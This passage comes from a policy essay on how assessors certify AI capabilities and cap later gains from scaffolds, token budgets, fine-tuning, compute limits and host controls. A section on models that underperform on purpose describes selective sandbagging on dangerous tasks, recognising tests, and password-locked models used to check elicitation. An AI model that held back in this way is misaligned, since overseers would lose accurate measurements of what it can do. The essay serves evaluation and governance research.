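The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the larger team from the effects of its newer model and head start, so it doesn't show that 1,000 agents are three times as efficient as a few dozen. Anthropic gave the larger team 60 statements to prove, which marked out a route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The experiment does show that a recent model needs less specialised scaffolding than its predecessor did.

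Comparing one team with another also doesn't show what a single agent would have done. DAPLab says that a proof of this size is "too large and interconnected for any single agent", but its evidence is that early attempts failed when agents lost track of the project and repeated each other's work. Those were failures of badly coordinated teams. The successful attempt doesn't show what the agents could do without human direction either, because a researcher directed them.

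According to an OpenAI account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That token count is 2,600 times the 50-million-token limit in AISI's cybersecurity tests, so using thousands of times more run-time compute than a test allows is no longer hypothetical. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra that Willison uses, the tokens would have cost about $6.5 million.

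### Teams against single agents at equal budgets

To test whether teamwork itself helps, researchers must give a single agent the same resources as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by matching the total number of steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six benchmarks.

Whether a team outperformed a single agent depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for one agent, because its members could search different sources at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 57%; the worst team scored 17%. One agent could make an object in three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it. The team split these moves into separate jobs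 and spent much of its budget on messages. On software repair, teams did slightly worse than single agents, but such small differences mean little with only 20 tasks per configuration.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If this were a general rule, it would make a training cap less effective, because teams would help most where a capped model was weak.

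Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users*, tested the rule on simulated customer service. They used a team of three agents, a planner, an agent with database access and a policy adviser, which shared one token budget. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

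Yang and Shi disclose that the team of agents had a serious handicap. The planner never saw the tool descriptions, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its record-change orders exactly as written. A better design would probably have narrowed the gap. Yang and Shi also point out that the statistical effect behind the 45% figure disappeared when Kim and colleagues applied a stricter correction.

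*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens of thinking, the single agent averaged 39% and the best team design 38%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and the best team design 37%.

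They support the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so the best possible reader of C does at least as well as the best possible reader of M.

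Real models are far from making the best possible use of the information they are given. A chain of reasoning adds no information to the question either, yet it lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in one pass. A team's message may likewise contain a result that another agent would have struggled to work out. Tran and Kiela partly account for this, predicting that teams can catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long or cluttered context.

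Large projects create that situation, but agents still have to coordinate well. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals. Formal proofs suit the tool-like arrangement because the work divides into separate statements and a program checks every result.

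Mixing models can also help. *AgentBalance* (2025) reports that its teams, which can combine different models, often beat single-model baselines at the same token cost. For a certificate, this is a different kind of gain, because a certified model working alongside a stronger one draws on capability that the assessor never tested.

The controlled studies used small tasks, so they don't show how teams compare with single agents on projects that take billions of tokens. At that scale, finishing sooner is a reason to use a team even if it wastes some of its budget. The 1,000 agents in Anthropic's second Fermat experiment wrote about two million tokens each. A single agent working at their average pace would have needed more than three years to write the same total.

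## How can an assessor allow for gains that come after the assessment?

A certificate issued today has to remain correct when people use next year's scaffolds, token budgets and training methods. An assessor can find some of the gains from these methods in advance by testing hard, but must allow a safety margin for the rest and reassess the model to catch any gains that exceed the margin. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) conceded that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. These precautions therefore make a wrong certificate less likely but can't rule one out.

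### Testing with the best enhancements available

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines try to estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without requiring the assessor to make all of that effort first. The assessor divides the tasks into a development set, used to improve the system, and a test set, kept back for the final score. The work then has four steps:

1. The assessor fine-tunes the model at least until it follows instructions, uses tools properly and makes a reasonable attempt at the goal.
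2. The assessor adds the best scaffold and tools available. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason step by step, a command line and a way to handle tasks that outgrow its context window.
3. The assessor runs the system on the development set and fixes the most important causes of failure. This continues until no major cause is left, or until the top five are fixed and new ones keep appearing.
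4. The assessor runs the test set, repairs any "spurious" failures and leaves the "real" ones.

When an assessor tests several scaffolds or versions of the model, the highest score counts. This rule would prevent many of the ten-point errors that come from relying on one reasonably good scaffold.

METR uses the term "trade-offs" for failures that are neither spurious nor real. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would fix that failure but might cause one on another task. The assessor can repair such failures during the final test, or look for a general fix on the development set and accept the failures that remain.

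METR also suggests, as a rough test, that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task can spot it and the errors mostly go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably has a correctable habit, while one that underestimates some and overestimates others is more likely to have a real limit.

Several signs suggest that the assessment itself has gone wrong. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the system was fitted too closely to the development tasks. Repairs and repeated runs should never lower the total score, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

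At the end, the assessor declares that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. Ideally, METR would have another team try to beat the score, and would later compare the projected capabilities with what the model could actually do. Without such checks, nobody would learn whether an assessor's margins are usually too small.

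### How much fine-tuning is enough?

Fine-tuning comes first because competent post-training added far more to GPT-4's score than METR's scaffolding did. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a developer to pass the assessment by training a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if it had the relevant ability immediately, or could gain it through post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This limit would cover many cheap enhancements, but it can miss important ones. At the prices in DeepSeek's report, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.3 million, so 1% would be about $53,000. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning that turned it into DeepSeek-R1 cost roughly $1 million, well above that limit.

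Anthropic also made its scoring rule allow for later training. In its tests of autonomous work, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could easily be raised. Passing half of the tasks triggered the alarm. This is an easy way to allow for reinforcement learning that makes rare successes common, but it can't account for what a model might learn from a stronger teacher model.

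Even a developer with a strong incentive to know what its models can do can leave simple techniques out of its evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked step-by-step prompting or selection of the best of several answers. It thought these evaluations were unlikely to have greatly underestimated its models' capabilities, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

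### Reporting a curve over token budgets

A single score also doesn't show how much a model would gain from a larger token budget. AISI recommends reporting scores at several budgets, and treating the score at the largest budget as a lower bound if scores are still rising at that point.

Suppose two models each break into 30 of the regulator's 100 practice machines with 1 million tokens per machine. A certificate based only on this score would be the same for both models. With 10 million and then 100 million tokens, the first model breaks into 31 both times, while the second breaks into 38 and then 46. If the danger threshold is 50 machines, the first model is still well below it. The second gains eight machines with every tenfold increase in tokens, so it would probably cross the threshold at 1 billion.

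AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete new tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. In an example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) states that the system should be able to spend at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 20-hour task would need a budget of at least $4,000 per attempt. AISI's 50-million-token cybersecurity runs cost about $10 on average, so by this standard even they may stop far too early on the longest tasks.

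The assessor should extend the curve of performance against token use to the number of tokens an attacker could afford on the last day of the certificate, when tokens will probably be cheaper. Even if the curve is flat, it applies only to the model and scaffold tested.

### A rule for the safety margin

Gains that the assessor could not test belong in the margin. If m is the measured level, g the factor by which capability may grow during the certificate's life, and D the level judged dangerous, the model should pass only if

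m × g < D

The rule needs a scale on which gains multiply, such as time horizon. The measured and dangerous levels must also refer to the same kind of task and the same success rate.

Suppose a regulator considers a system dangerous if it succeeds 80% of the time at break-ins that would take an expert 40 hours. The assessor measures the model's horizon with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's results suggest that raising the budget to 50 million tokens would lengthen the horizon about sevenfold. The assessor also assumes that better scaffolds will double the horizon before the certificate expires. If the two gains multiply, g is 14, and the measured horizon must be below 40/14, or about 2.9 hours.

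The answer is sensitive to how the gains combine:

| Assumption | Combined factor | Highest measured horizon allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold gain overlaps completely with the budget gain | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| They overlap in part (the scaffold factor is raised to the power 0.6) | 10.6 | 3.8 hours |
| They multiply fully | 14 | 2.9 hours |
| They multiply fully, and a new method triples the horizon | 42 | 57 minutes |

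The 0.6 is Lifland and colleagues' guess for combining different types of enhancement. The gains plausibly overlap, because a good scaffold often works partly by helping the model use more tokens. But a better scaffold could also make a large budget more useful, in which case the combined gain would exceed 14.

An unexpected method is harder to allow for because it can appear after the assessor has issued the certificate. A model certified at 2.8 hours would reach about 39 hours with the expected gains, just inside the limit. If an unexpected method then tripled its horizon, it would reach almost 118 hours.

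If the assessor measured with 50 million tokens from the start, the result would already include the gain from the larger budget, instead of relying on an estimated factor of 7. The assessor would then allow only for the factor of 2 from scaffolds, and the limit would become 20 hours. This limit is no more lenient, because a model with a 2.9-hour horizon at the smaller budget should have a horizon of about 20 hours at the larger one. The advantage is that the gain from a larger budget varies between models, and the assessor would now know it for the model in question.

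The measurement has its own error. Under METR's protocol, an assessor who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold if the 95% confidence interval includes it. A measured horizon of 2.5 hours with an interval from 1.5 to 4 hours would therefore not be enough to place a model below the 2.9-hour limit.

METR's protocol also adjusts the measured score before comparing it with the threshold, by an amount that depends on what the developer wants to do. Publishing the weights, for example, requires an allowance for fine-tuning by outsiders. METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds and offered only a "very conservative" bound: if the measured horizon was below one hour, then possessing, using or deploying the model, or scaling it up by as much as fourfold, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1%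 risk of catastrophe.

### What happened to Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy expressed its margin in "effective compute", roughly the training compute a model would have needed without improved training methods. The company aimed to make its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at the danger level, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that had only just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

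Such a buffer can cover ordinary growth in training, but it would offer little protection against a major new enhancement. Davidson and colleagues estimated in a 2023 review that enhancements typically give a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 30. A gain of 10 would take any model inside the buffer past the danger level.

The sixfold buffer also proved hard to establish. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to provide it, and that it could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. In its revised policy, Anthropic dropped the figure and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. By version 2.2, in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far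 away" from the thresholds.

The current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, sets no numerical margin either. Anthropic now organises its recommendations for the industry around strong arguments for safety. Omitting a number avoids false precision. But an outsider can check whether a developer kept to a factor of 6, whereas "sufficiently far" is open to interpretation, particularly when the developer makes the judgement and wants to release the model.

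### When to reassess

Anthropic's policies have used three different sets of triggers:

| Version | What triggers an assessment or report | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements | Informal estimates |
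| July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of individual models | No fixed number |

The three-month interval was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which a trigger based on training might miss. Anthropic lengthened it because frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough tests and better methods. Its last round under the old rule finished three days late, and it said the delay improved the elicitation.

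Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both requirements depend on Anthropic deploying or using a new model. If an outsider publishes a scaffold that triples an older model's time horizon, neither requirement clearly applies, and Anthropic may not have to analyse the gain until its next regular Risk Report, up to six months later.

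In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi says the rewritten policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility, and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Flexibility has some value here because a fixed trigger can miss a new kind of enhancement, but it also gives the developer more freedom to decide that no reassessment is needed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines quick evaluations, which suit frequent releases, with periodic "deeper dives" that check whether the quick ones still work. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability. One of its definitions of Critical in cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model", so that threshold applies to the model together with its tools. OpenAI can reopen existing assessments when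 new data appears, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

OpenAI's model Astra shows how quickly an assessment can change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did, "with the right tools and access". OpenAI had already applied its strictest security measures to work involving Astra, and it promised to revise the framework to cover both training and deployment.

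The assessor could base a more direct trigger for reassessment on the margin rule. Each factor in the rule is a prediction, so the assessor can write down in advance what would prove it wrong. If the assessor assumed that scaffolds would at most double the horizon, a published scaffold that triples the horizon of a similar model should start a reassessment at once, without waiting for the scheduled date. Someone would have to look for such results regularly, and attackers may keep their best methods secret.

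A trigger is useful only if it leads to action. Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what the company would do if a deployed model proved more capable than its tests had indicated. The company would stop selling the model to new customers, examine existing uses for serious risks, and add safeguards quickly if it found an emergency. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

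### Replacing the unknown user

An assessor can't test what every future user will do. Redwood Research's argument for when elicitation bounds risk therefore relies on a test team at least as dangerous as those users. If that team, with the same access, can't get the model to do serious harm, weaker users shouldn't be able to either.

A team that is a fair stand-in for lone terrorists probably isn't a fair stand-in for an intelligence agency, which could spend more and use unpublished methods.

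Public methods keep improving, but the argument can still hold as long as someone repeats the test. When a new scaffold appears, the test team can read about it just as lone attackers can. Repeated testing lets assessors treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones, each with its own bound.

The bound may be out of date between tests. Repeating the test helps little once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer act on a bad result.

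### Models that underperform on purpose

An assessor can make the same substitution for a model that may be sandbagging. They then need a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously in the test as the original might in deployment.

One approach is to show that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out a strategy for sandbagging, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does well on easy problems and worse on hard ones, as expected. Redwood thought models at the time could not yet sandbag in a targeted way. Since models now more often distinguish tests from real use, assessors can rely less on that judgement. Trends from earlier models are also little help with abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling a monitoring system.

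The other approach is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test and see whether its score jumps. This works only if the model also holds back during the training and the training penalises it for doing so. Redwood Research distinguishes habits that appear across many tasks from those concentrated on a few. A general reluctance to cause harm appears across many tasks, so training will probably remove it. Consistent with this, further training nearly eliminated the model's refusals in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

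Highly selective sandbagging is harder to find. Suppose an assessor has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training won't remove the behavior. However, sandbagging on a few tasks leaves an odd gap in the model's scores, and sandbagging on many gives training more chances to remove it. The assessor will notice the gap only if they know what score to expect.

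A model trained to imitate human examples may copy them as well as it can during training, then recognise its own writing in the test and hold back. Copying people could also make a model perform worse, since the two may work differently. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategy, but it can reinforce only successes that occur. A model that deliberately fails every attempt looks the same to the assessor as one that lacks the ability.

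METR suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one that a developer has trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. The assessor tries to recover the model's full ability without the password, then compares the result with its unlocked score. If the model can break into 60 machines with the password but the assessor gets it into only 45 without it, the procedure has missed a quarter of its ability. A locked model may be an easier test, though, than one that actively adapts to avoid detection.

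Where doubts remain, OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, or a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it were not sandbagging. This bound would replace m in the margin rule. Choosing it is difficult because a test the model deliberately failed may reveal little about its real level.

### Would a safe margin forbid useful models?

A wide margin excludes models that would never have become dangerous, and customers lose the benefits of those models. GPT-5, released in 2025, would probably have exceeded METR's one-hour bound, since its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, although the two horizons use different scoring. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so if regulators required every model to stay under one hour, they would ban most of the agents people now find useful.

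The objection is weaker than the factor of 14 suggests. The factor of 7 for larger budgets describes what a customer can already do by paying for more tokens, so leaving it out would mean measuring the model badly. Only the factor of 2 for future scaffolds guards against gains that may not happen. Faisal reports that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, this precaution would hold certified models back by a few months, and allowing for a surprise gain as large as threefold would add almost six months.

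Exceeding the limit also needn't lead to a permanent ban. METR intended its protocol as an early warning, and suggested that the right response would often be to pause and develop a more thorough evaluation. It also warned that a developer under commercial pressure might design this evaluation to get the answer it wanted, so independent experts would have to examine it.

Certificates that expire sooner would need a smaller margin for new methods. If scaffolds double the horizon over a year at a steady rate, they multiply it by about 1.41 in six months and 1.19 in three. With the horizon measured at the large token budget, the limit would rise from 20 hours for a one-year certificate to 28 for six months and 34 for three. But new methods don't arrive at a steady rate, and one published the day after the test can use up the whole margin. Frequent testing also takes a lot of time and money.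 METR designed its protocol to take a small team around a month and cost a few million dollars, so quarterly testing would occupy the team for a third of the year.

Monitoring can allow a smaller margin because the developer may notice misuse before it causes serious harm. OpenAI monitors its most capable models during training and testing that involve tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the run-time compute of the monitored work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes safeguards against misuse for models released to customers. Monitoring customers' use might reveal an unusual scaffold or an enormous token budget, but a fast attack could be over before anyone reacts.

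Restricting access makes Redwood Research's comparison easier, because the test team has to represent fewer users and knows more about them. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for giving some dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users, such as cancer researchers who need a model's knowledge of biology and agree to strict security. A regulator could accept a smaller margin for these users than for the general public, as long as the weights stay secure.

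None of these three approaches works for a model whose weights are already public. The margin for such a model would have to cover every enhancement people invent for as long as copies of it exist.

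## What would a cap have to limit besides the base model?

A safety margin accounts for later capability gains. A regulator could also try to prevent some of them by restricting what each enhancement needs, such as chips, tokens, tools, access to the weights, or the research that produces new methods. These restrictions would do little unless someone could detect violations.

| Limit on | Enhancements it restrains | Who could observe a breach | Main gap |
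|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | New, larger base models | Cloud companies; inspectors in data centres | Models that already exist |
| Post-training compute | Reinforcement learning and large-scale fine-tuning | The same, for large runs | Cheap distillation; small private clusters |
| Computing speed of a facility | Fast training; very large teams of agents | Inspectors; power companies; satellites, for the largest sites | Small facilities |
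| Tokens per user | Long runs and repeated attempts | The company that hosts the model | Multiple accounts; private copies |
| Tool permissions | Tools and scaffolds | The host, for tools on its own servers | Tools on the customer's computer |
| Release of weights | Everything outsiders do with their own copy | Anyone, if the weights are published; perhaps nobody, if they are stolen | Copies that already exist |
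| Research | New methods of every kind | Funders, publishers, colleagues who report it | Small or secret projects |

The table has no separate row for prompting. A host can filter requests and answers, but when someone runs a model on a private computer, nobody else sees what they type.

### Limits on training in the treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical thresholds: *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other four focus on verification and don't specify thresholds.

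| Proposal | Ban on training above (operations) | Ban on post-training above (operations) | Licence or monitoring for training above (operations) | Ban on computing speed above (operations per second) | Licence or monitoring for speed above (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | None | 16 H100 chips, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
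| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | None, but a licence for changes that increase capability | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before a model is trained.

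Their proposal is the only one of the eight with a strict limit on post-training, and they aim that limit at models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those copies, but it might stop them from making large improvements. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without this rule, someone could take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and add almost another 10²⁴. The rule cuts the permitted addition to a tenth of that.

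Such a limit would stop a developer from discovering a way of reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning, but not from training a model to copy one that already exists. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1 took roughly 20% as much, or 6 × 10²³, which is six times the limit. But V3's own post-training, which included imitating the reasoning of R1 models, took only about 0.2% as much, or 6 × 10²¹, which is below even the level at which the agreement would require monitoring.

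The licence that Miotti and colleagues propose would cover a modification that made a model much more capable, even if it used little compute. Breaches would be hard to detect, because someone would have to test the modified model to find out whether it needed a licence. A compute limit is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and hours without testing the model.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require training between the monitoring level and the ban to use only methods on an approved list and to have written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, could stay outside the monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. It would need two years to perform 10²⁴, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. At the same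 speed, however, its owner could break the agreement by reaching the post-training limit in 73 days, with no inspector present.

Larger runs are easier to observe, at least where the owner of the chips cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through its chips and describes the billing data that cloud companies already collect as the most readily available evidence. Software has also identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that count their own operations and stop at a ceiling. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

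### Limits on computing speed

The limits on training cap the total number of operations in a run, whereas a limit on computing speed sets the minimum time the run takes. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a facility would need more than three years to perform the 10²⁷ operations that their training ban forbids. At Aguirre's maximum of 10²⁰, it would need less than four months. A lower speed limit therefore gives inspectors more time to discover a secret run.

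Whoever enforces a cap would still have to find the facility. Aguirre's proposed limit on computing speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, and Miotti and colleagues' to about 10,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s by its large cooling plant. With 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, which is about where Miotti and colleagues would start requiring a licence, everything fits in a 12-metre container. The estimate that satellites can usually spot 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis, and an owner who tried to hide the site might conceal that many or more.

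Speed limits also apply to running a model, so in principle they cover run-time compute, but they are far too high to stop a single attacker. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter. Sixteen H100s working at a tenth of their full speed could process about 8,000 tokens a second across parallel tasks. At that rate, 50 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's cybersecurity tests, would take under two hours. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem would take more than six months. A limit on unmonitored clusters could therefore slow very large teams of agents, but it wouldn't prevent the budget increase that lengthened AISI's time horizons about sevenfold.

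Chip memory would not stop today's best open models from running on a cluster that the proposed treaty leaves unmonitored. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s holds 1,280 gigabytes.

### Restrictions on research

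Limits on compute become less effective as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. They are particularly worried about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning or run-time compute, because it could come with little warning.

The draft treaty doesn't make clear whether developing a better scaffold would be legal. Its text restricts research on training methods and chips, and its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that don't change the weights, such as prompting. Yet the commentary argues that the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used at run time.

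A cap would also be much harder to enforce on scaffolds than on training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview them and keep track of their jobs. But a scaffold is an ordinary program, and millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. In the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiments, a strong model wrote useful scaffolds for weaker ones, so people may not need much expertise to invent new ones. Funding rules and bans on publication could slow the spread of new scaffolds, but they would do considerable harm to ordinary software development.

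### What the law requires after a change

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models rather than capping capability. Providers have further duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act leaves open who is responsible when someone else modifies a model. The European Commission addressed this in guidelines that treat the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

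The guidelines treat a modification as a significant change when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls the one-third figure an indicative rule of thumb and treats the significant change as the real test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* words the threshold more firmly, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third.

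If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an outsider modifying it would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to cross the European threshold. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use 3 × 10²³, about a thirty-third of that. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, the 1% run would cost about $500,000, and a run that reached the threshold would cost nearly $18 million. OpenAI imagined an attacker with $1 million for its gpt-oss tests, and that attacker would stay far below the threshold. The 1% run would still use three times as much compute as Scher and colleagues' post-training limit allows.

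The one-third compute threshold would also have missed the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 if an outsider had done it, because it used only 20% of the original model's training compute. The Commission could still argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly. A new scaffold or a larger token budget uses no training compute, so the compute test cannot detect it.

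The high threshold protects small businesses. Many European companies adapt existing models, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that those making small modifications shouldn't be "unduly burdened". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that modifiers who cross the threshold have duties only for their own modification. But however much the original provider trains the model further, the law treats the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue.

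The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to requiring a fresh assessment. Signatories must update their report on a model when something materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Further post-training, new tools and more run-time compute can all do this. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified version of a frontier model. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the federal executive order that had required reports on training above 10²⁶ operations.

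These duties fall mainly on developers, and they are harder to apply to a scaffold built by an outsider. A signatory of the European code might have to reassess its model because of such a scaffold, but the scaffold would not clearly count under the Californian law because it doesn't modify the model.

### What a host can limit

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control much more than a treaty on training can. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while people use it. Fifteen of them rely on technology that major providers already sell, including token counts for each request, rate limits, tool permissions, output filters and ways to suspend a customer.

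The rating means only that the technology for limits at run time exists, so such limits may be less practical than the rating suggests. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources who tries to get round them, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state. Against a state that operates the model itself, none was judged adequate and 17 were judged outright inadequate. These are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but no second rater checked the ratings against different adversaries.

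Providers also set existing token limits for a different purpose, to share out capacity, prevent abuse and manage billing. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest up to 10 million. If all 50 million tokens of a long AISI run counted against these limits, the run would take about 28 hours on the lowest tier and five minutes on the highest, so even the stricter limit would delay a patient attacker by only about a day. To enforce the conditions of a certificate, the host would have to limit the total tokens used on a task. But the host sees only requests, and one person can spread those over several accounts.

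Providers could make run-time compute part of the assessment by declaring a maximum. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, proposes that they state the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they deploy. Neither step requires a scientific breakthrough. But Caparelli Piochi also points out that an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task. With a maximum of 100,000 tokens a call, 500 calls could use 50 million tokens, so a useful declaration would have to state a maximum for the whole task.

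Limits on tools work best when the tools run on the host's servers, because the host can then refuse to browse the web or confine a program to an isolated computer. But often the model only writes a command, and the customer's scaffold runs it. Ansari notes that Anthropic's command-line tool works this way, with the customer responsible for isolating it. The host can then block the text of a suspicious command but can't stop the customer from connecting the model to other tools.

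Better monitoring would close some of these gaps but reduce privacy. Counting a customer's tokens reveals fairly little, whereas deciding whether ten accounts are working on the same break-in requires reading their requests. Ansari compares the legal problem to surveillance of communications, and considers the law much less developed than the technology.

### Open weights and stolen weights

The host applies all of these controls, and someone with a private copy of the weights doesn't need a host. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If such a model were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

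Once a model's weights are published, a regulator can limit very little. For these models, Caparelli Piochi asks for disclosure in the model's documentation instead of a declared budget, but disclosure doesn't restrain anyone. Large-scale further training might still be visible in a data centre. One advantage of publication is that assessors can keep testing the model with each new scaffold and warn people about what they find.

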